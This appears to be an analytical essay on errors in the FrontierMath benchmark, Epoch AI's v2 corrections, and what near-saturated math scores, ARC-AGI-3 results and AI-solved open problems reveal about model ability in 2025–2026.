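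The early estimate of 5%, which counted only problems where a reviewer noticed an error, is too low to be explained by bad luck. If the second reviewers had checked just 20 problems, each with a 42% chance of containing an error, and had caught every error, the chance of their finding at most one flawed problem would have been about 1 in 3,500. Unless the problems that Epoch added later were much worse, the reviewers must have overlooked most of the errors, perhaps seven out of eight.

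A problem can have errors in its wording, its official answer or the script that checks submissions. To be sure of the answer, a reviewer has to repeat much of the author's work, which may take a specialist days. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but it also makes it easy to miss the author's mistakes. Ordinary mathematical publishing has the same weakness. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, notes that anyone can in principle replicate a mathematical paper just by reading it, yet mathematicians know that the published literature contains mistakes. Epoch's rule against guessable answers made errors even harder to spot, because nobody can tell by looking that a 25-digit number is wrong.

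In 2024 the models couldn't help find errors either, because they got nearly every problem wrong, so a disagreement with the official answer wasn't evidence of a mistake. That had changed by January 2026, when Epoch AI found faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4. In one, the grader had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models, and Epoch restored their points. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch corrected it and retested every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it.

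Outsiders could not find the remaining errors because the other problems were kept secret to prevent contamination. Even errors in the public samples took months to correct. The one in the first sample stood for four months, and Epoch AI did not fix the wording of another problem, from a public set dated February 2025, until January 2026. Several models had correctly answered that problem as written, with 281,718,171,540, but the official answer was different. Far fewer people had read the hundreds of private problems, and Epoch's contract required OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

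Epoch has since tried other approaches. Its Erdős benchmark uses problems stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). The benchmark needs no official answers, which removes one source of error, but the formal statement of a problem can still be wrong. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026) announced Benchmark Reviews, an Epoch project that audits the quality of AI benchmarks.

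### What the corrections did to the scores

Scores rose sharply on v2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives that model 35.4% on Tier 4 under v1, which is 17 of 48 problems. The Decoder reports about 75% from Epoch's test on v2, or roughly 31 of the 41 private problems that remained. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved none of the seven problems Epoch removed and newly solved all twelve it corrected, it would have reached only 29 of 41, or 71%, so at least a couple of the new successes, and probably more, must have another cause. Epoch ran the v2 tests at maximum reasoning effort, which may have helped, and a model's score varies somewhat from run to run. Still, most of the increase probably came from repairing the test.

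The order of the models should have changed much less than their scores. Stanford University (2025) warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weak models and penalise better ones. On FrontierMath, errors probably penalised good models more than they promoted weak ones, because a model's answer rarely matches a wrong 20-digit answer in the key. Such an error lowers the scores only of models that solve the problem correctly. The strongest models therefore lost the most, and the differences between them shrank. On v1, GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.4 Pro by only 2.4 points on Tiers 1–3 and 1.6 on Tier 4. Both models may have been running out of problems with correct answers, which would make progress look slower than it was.

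Some models also lost points to technical failures. Tier 4 scores for the two models below are based on only 48 problems, so a few lost answers can change a model's rank. Epoch AI marked Gemini 3 Pro wrong on 3 of them because Google's servers kept returning errors. xAI's Grok 4 had connection failures on 8 and answered one problem correctly, for a score of 2%. xAI paid for the Grok 4 evaluation, and Epoch kept full control over what it published.

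The faulty answers could provide a sharper test for leakage than the held-out comparison. A model that has learned a leaked solution will repeat its wrong answer, while one that works through the problem will almost never arrive at the same wrong 20-digit number by chance. Epoch could count how often OpenAI's models gave official answers in the v1 runs that later proved wrong. A model will sometimes make the same mistake as the problem's author, so the count on the held-out problems would provide the baseline.

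## What near-perfect scores say about useful ability

FrontierMath scores rose from about 2% to almost 100% in 22 months. Part of the rise came from the June 2026 repairs, so the v1 and v2 rows in this table are not directly comparable.

| Date | Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | v1 | 2% | – |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | v1 | 29% | 10% |
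| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | – | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | – | 98% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the last score as 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. By then the best score on Tiers 1–3 had reportedly reached about 94%.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from launch to reported saturation in 14 months. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 量子位, the top score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. All the models together had solved three problems, relying on correct assumptions that they had not justified. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. By March 2026, Epoch had seen models solve 20 of the 48 private problems at least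 once. On 12 September, 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem and that Epoch now considered the tier saturated.

Jay Pantone wrote that last problem. He had found unintended numerical shortcuts in earlier solutions to his problems, but he said the model's approach this time was quite close to his own. This is only one solution, but it suggests that the model did not need a shortcut to finish the set.

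### The 70% ceiling

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many problems the models could solve at all. A single run measures how reliably a model succeeds, so finding which problems it can ever solve takes repeated runs. Pass@N is the share of problems a model solves at least once in N runs. Even one success in many attempts is informative because lucky guesses are so unlikely.

Epoch did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and found that each doubling of the number of runs added less to pass@N than the one before. Some earlier experiments had suggested that pass@N grows with the logarithm of N, so each doubling adds the same number of percentage points. If that were true of FrontierMath, a model would eventually solve every problem given enough runs.

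| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Gain from doubling (points) | – | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Epoch concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%. To check this, Epoch drew ten problems at random from those no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them.

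Epoch then added 95 other runs it already had, which brought the total solved to 165 problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 that no other system had. Epoch allowed 7 more percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for everything else, which gave a ceiling of 70%. It assumed that another 10% of the problems contained errors, which left about 20% that were probably too hard for the models of the time.

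The 2026 audit suggests that errors accounted for much more of the ceiling, although this is an inference from totals and depends on which problems were faulty. A problem with a wrong official answer usually stays unsolved, however many attempts a model gets. Epoch eventually corrected or removed 43% of Tiers 1–3. At that rate, about 124 of the 290 private problems were faulty, and 125 were unsolved in October 2025. The close match is probably partly luck, since models may have solved some of the faulty problems anyway. But even if only a third of the private problems had fatal errors, as Epoch's first announcement suggested, those 97 problems could account for more than three-quarters of the unsolved ones. Most of the ten problems in Epoch's check may have been impossible to get right, in which case the extra attempts revealed little about GPT-5.

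GPT-5 also had real limits. Its 32 runs solved 134 problems between them, well short of the 165 that the whole pool solved.

The same reasoning makes the later v1 scores look better. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, solving 145 of the 290 problems. If only 166 to 193 of them had usable answers, it solved between 75% and 87% of those. Epoch had projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026. A score that high was probably impossible on v1, where GPT-5.5 Pro reached about 52%, but the projection was too low for v2.

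Epoch AI had also proposed that future gains mainly on problems some model had already solved would show that models were becoming more reliable, while solving many new problems would be a meaningful advance in capability. The corrections make this distinction harder to apply, because a model may solve a problem for the first time only because Epoch has fixed it.

### What a high score lets us conclude

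Even before the corrections, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thought that tests of this kind had outlived their usefulness. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, Burnham (2026) wrote that they usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. He suggested that new benchmarks drop at least one of these features. They could use images, much longer tasks, human graders, or tasks that no human knows how to do.

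In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* (2026), Burnham said that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He also said that a model that does well on a benchmark can generally do tasks like the ones in it. For FrontierMath, this means that mathematicians can now expect a leading model to solve a precisely stated problem with a computable answer, even one that would take a specialist days.

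His colleague Tom Adamczewski replied that it is hard to say which tasks count as similar. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, he would have expected much larger effects on the economy than followed. He suspected that long, complicated real-world work may be inherently hard to turn into a benchmark. His worry applies to FrontierMath too, since its problems fully state what the solver has to find.

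Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which gives some reason to generalise further. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) relies on this correlation to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the correlation. AI companies may work on each domain separately, for example by buying training data for it, so that every new model improves in all of them. Or models may have an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, perhaps related to how long they can keep up coherent reasoning.

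If there is a general ability, a high FrontierMath score should predict good performance on work that no company has trained for, but it shouldn't if companies improve each domain separately. Epoch leaves the question open but has some evidence of generalisation. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, even though companies are unlikely to have trained them on it.

The correlation is also too loose to rank the leading models. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra the highest overall ECI, 166, and a record 170 on the math version. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The comparison in OpenAI's announcement has even larger mismatches:

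| | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Terminal-Bench Science | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 64.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 52.6% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 21.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 22.4% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

OpenAI lists the second test under academic work and the third under professional work. Claude Opus 5 has the lowest Tier 4 score of the five models, yet it beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on both of the other tests. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are tied on Tier 4, but Fable 5.1 scores more than twice as high on Terminal-Bench Science. The best model on Tier 4 also leads on the other two tests, but among the remaining four, Tier 4 is a poor guide to which model will do better at other work.

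### Tests that are easy for people

Another approach is to look for tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started. Its rationale is that a model can become very good at mathematics by training on a lot of it, so that skill is little evidence of how well the model would learn something new. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a task that most people pick up quickly and AI can't do is direct evidence that AI falls short of AGI.

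The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and people can solve all of the games. The foundation also counts the actions a player needs, because a player can win by brute-force search without learning much about the game.

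GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so one model came close to a perfect score on both kinds of test. At its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that the model was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

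This result weakens the claim that tests that are easy for humans would expose a gap that FrontierMath misses. It also makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra is good only at mathematics. Some odd failures remain in other models. Burnham noted in May that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K word problem wrong, and that some models advised walking to a nearby carwash to get a car cleaned. He thought such examples were getting harder to find and probably mattered little in practice, because a model doing a larger task would have a chance to catch the mistake.

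ARC-AGI-3 also illustrates a more basic complaint about benchmarks, that a percentage has no clear unit. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In the foundation's standard setup, where the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%. o3-mini's two FrontierMath scores, 11% and 32%, also came from different setups.

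Even under identical conditions, a ten-point gain on FrontierMath does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and in what makes them hard. A result such as "fewer actions than the median person" is easier to interpret than any FrontierMath score because it compares the model with people. Epoch AI hopes it might one day be able to translate a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into revenue. In mathematics, a simpler measure is the number of previously unsolved problems a model solves.

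### Unsolved problems

In January 2026 Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. Burnham said on the podcast that no generalisation from these problems to useful work is required, because some mathematician wants each of them solved. GPT-5.4 Pro had just set records on both parts of FrontierMath when Epoch tried it on the set, but it solved none of the problems. It made some new observations about one, though that problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind.

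Plenty of other evidence soon emerged that AI could solve open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* lists several cases, beginning on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The best published score on Tier 4 was then about 40%, so AI could produce important results without near-perfect scores. But it was hard to tell how often AI succeeded. Terence Tao observed in a 2026 lecture that most such evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announced their successes but not their failures, and often did not disclose the costs or how much mathematicians had helped.

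The Erdős benchmark addresses most of these complaints. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems in his catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős, looking for ones that were important and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean. Burnham reported that GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

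GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems. The Erdős problems are much harder, but having to write proofs in Lean also lowers the score. The proof about the unit distance conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library. A model could find a proof and still run out of money before it finished formalising it.

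With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems. Each successful attempt cost at most $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, most of which was spent on failed attempts.

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October showed that a model with a low success rate can still produce many results if it tries enough problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solved special cases of another 27%. Its full solutions covered about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. A model that fails 94% of the time would score very low on a benchmark, but at that price it can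 be extremely useful to mathematics, especially when a computer can check its work. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which allows such a check.

Some of the solved problems were well known. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. For the nine typical problems with usable data, Binder estimates that each solution cost $110 on average, though a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow cost about $2.7 million.

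Ordinary mathematicians had begun to use AI before most of these results appeared. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Some of that increase may be because mathematicians have become more willing to mention it. 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, so in about three-quarters of the papers that acknowledged AI, it seems to have played a smaller part.
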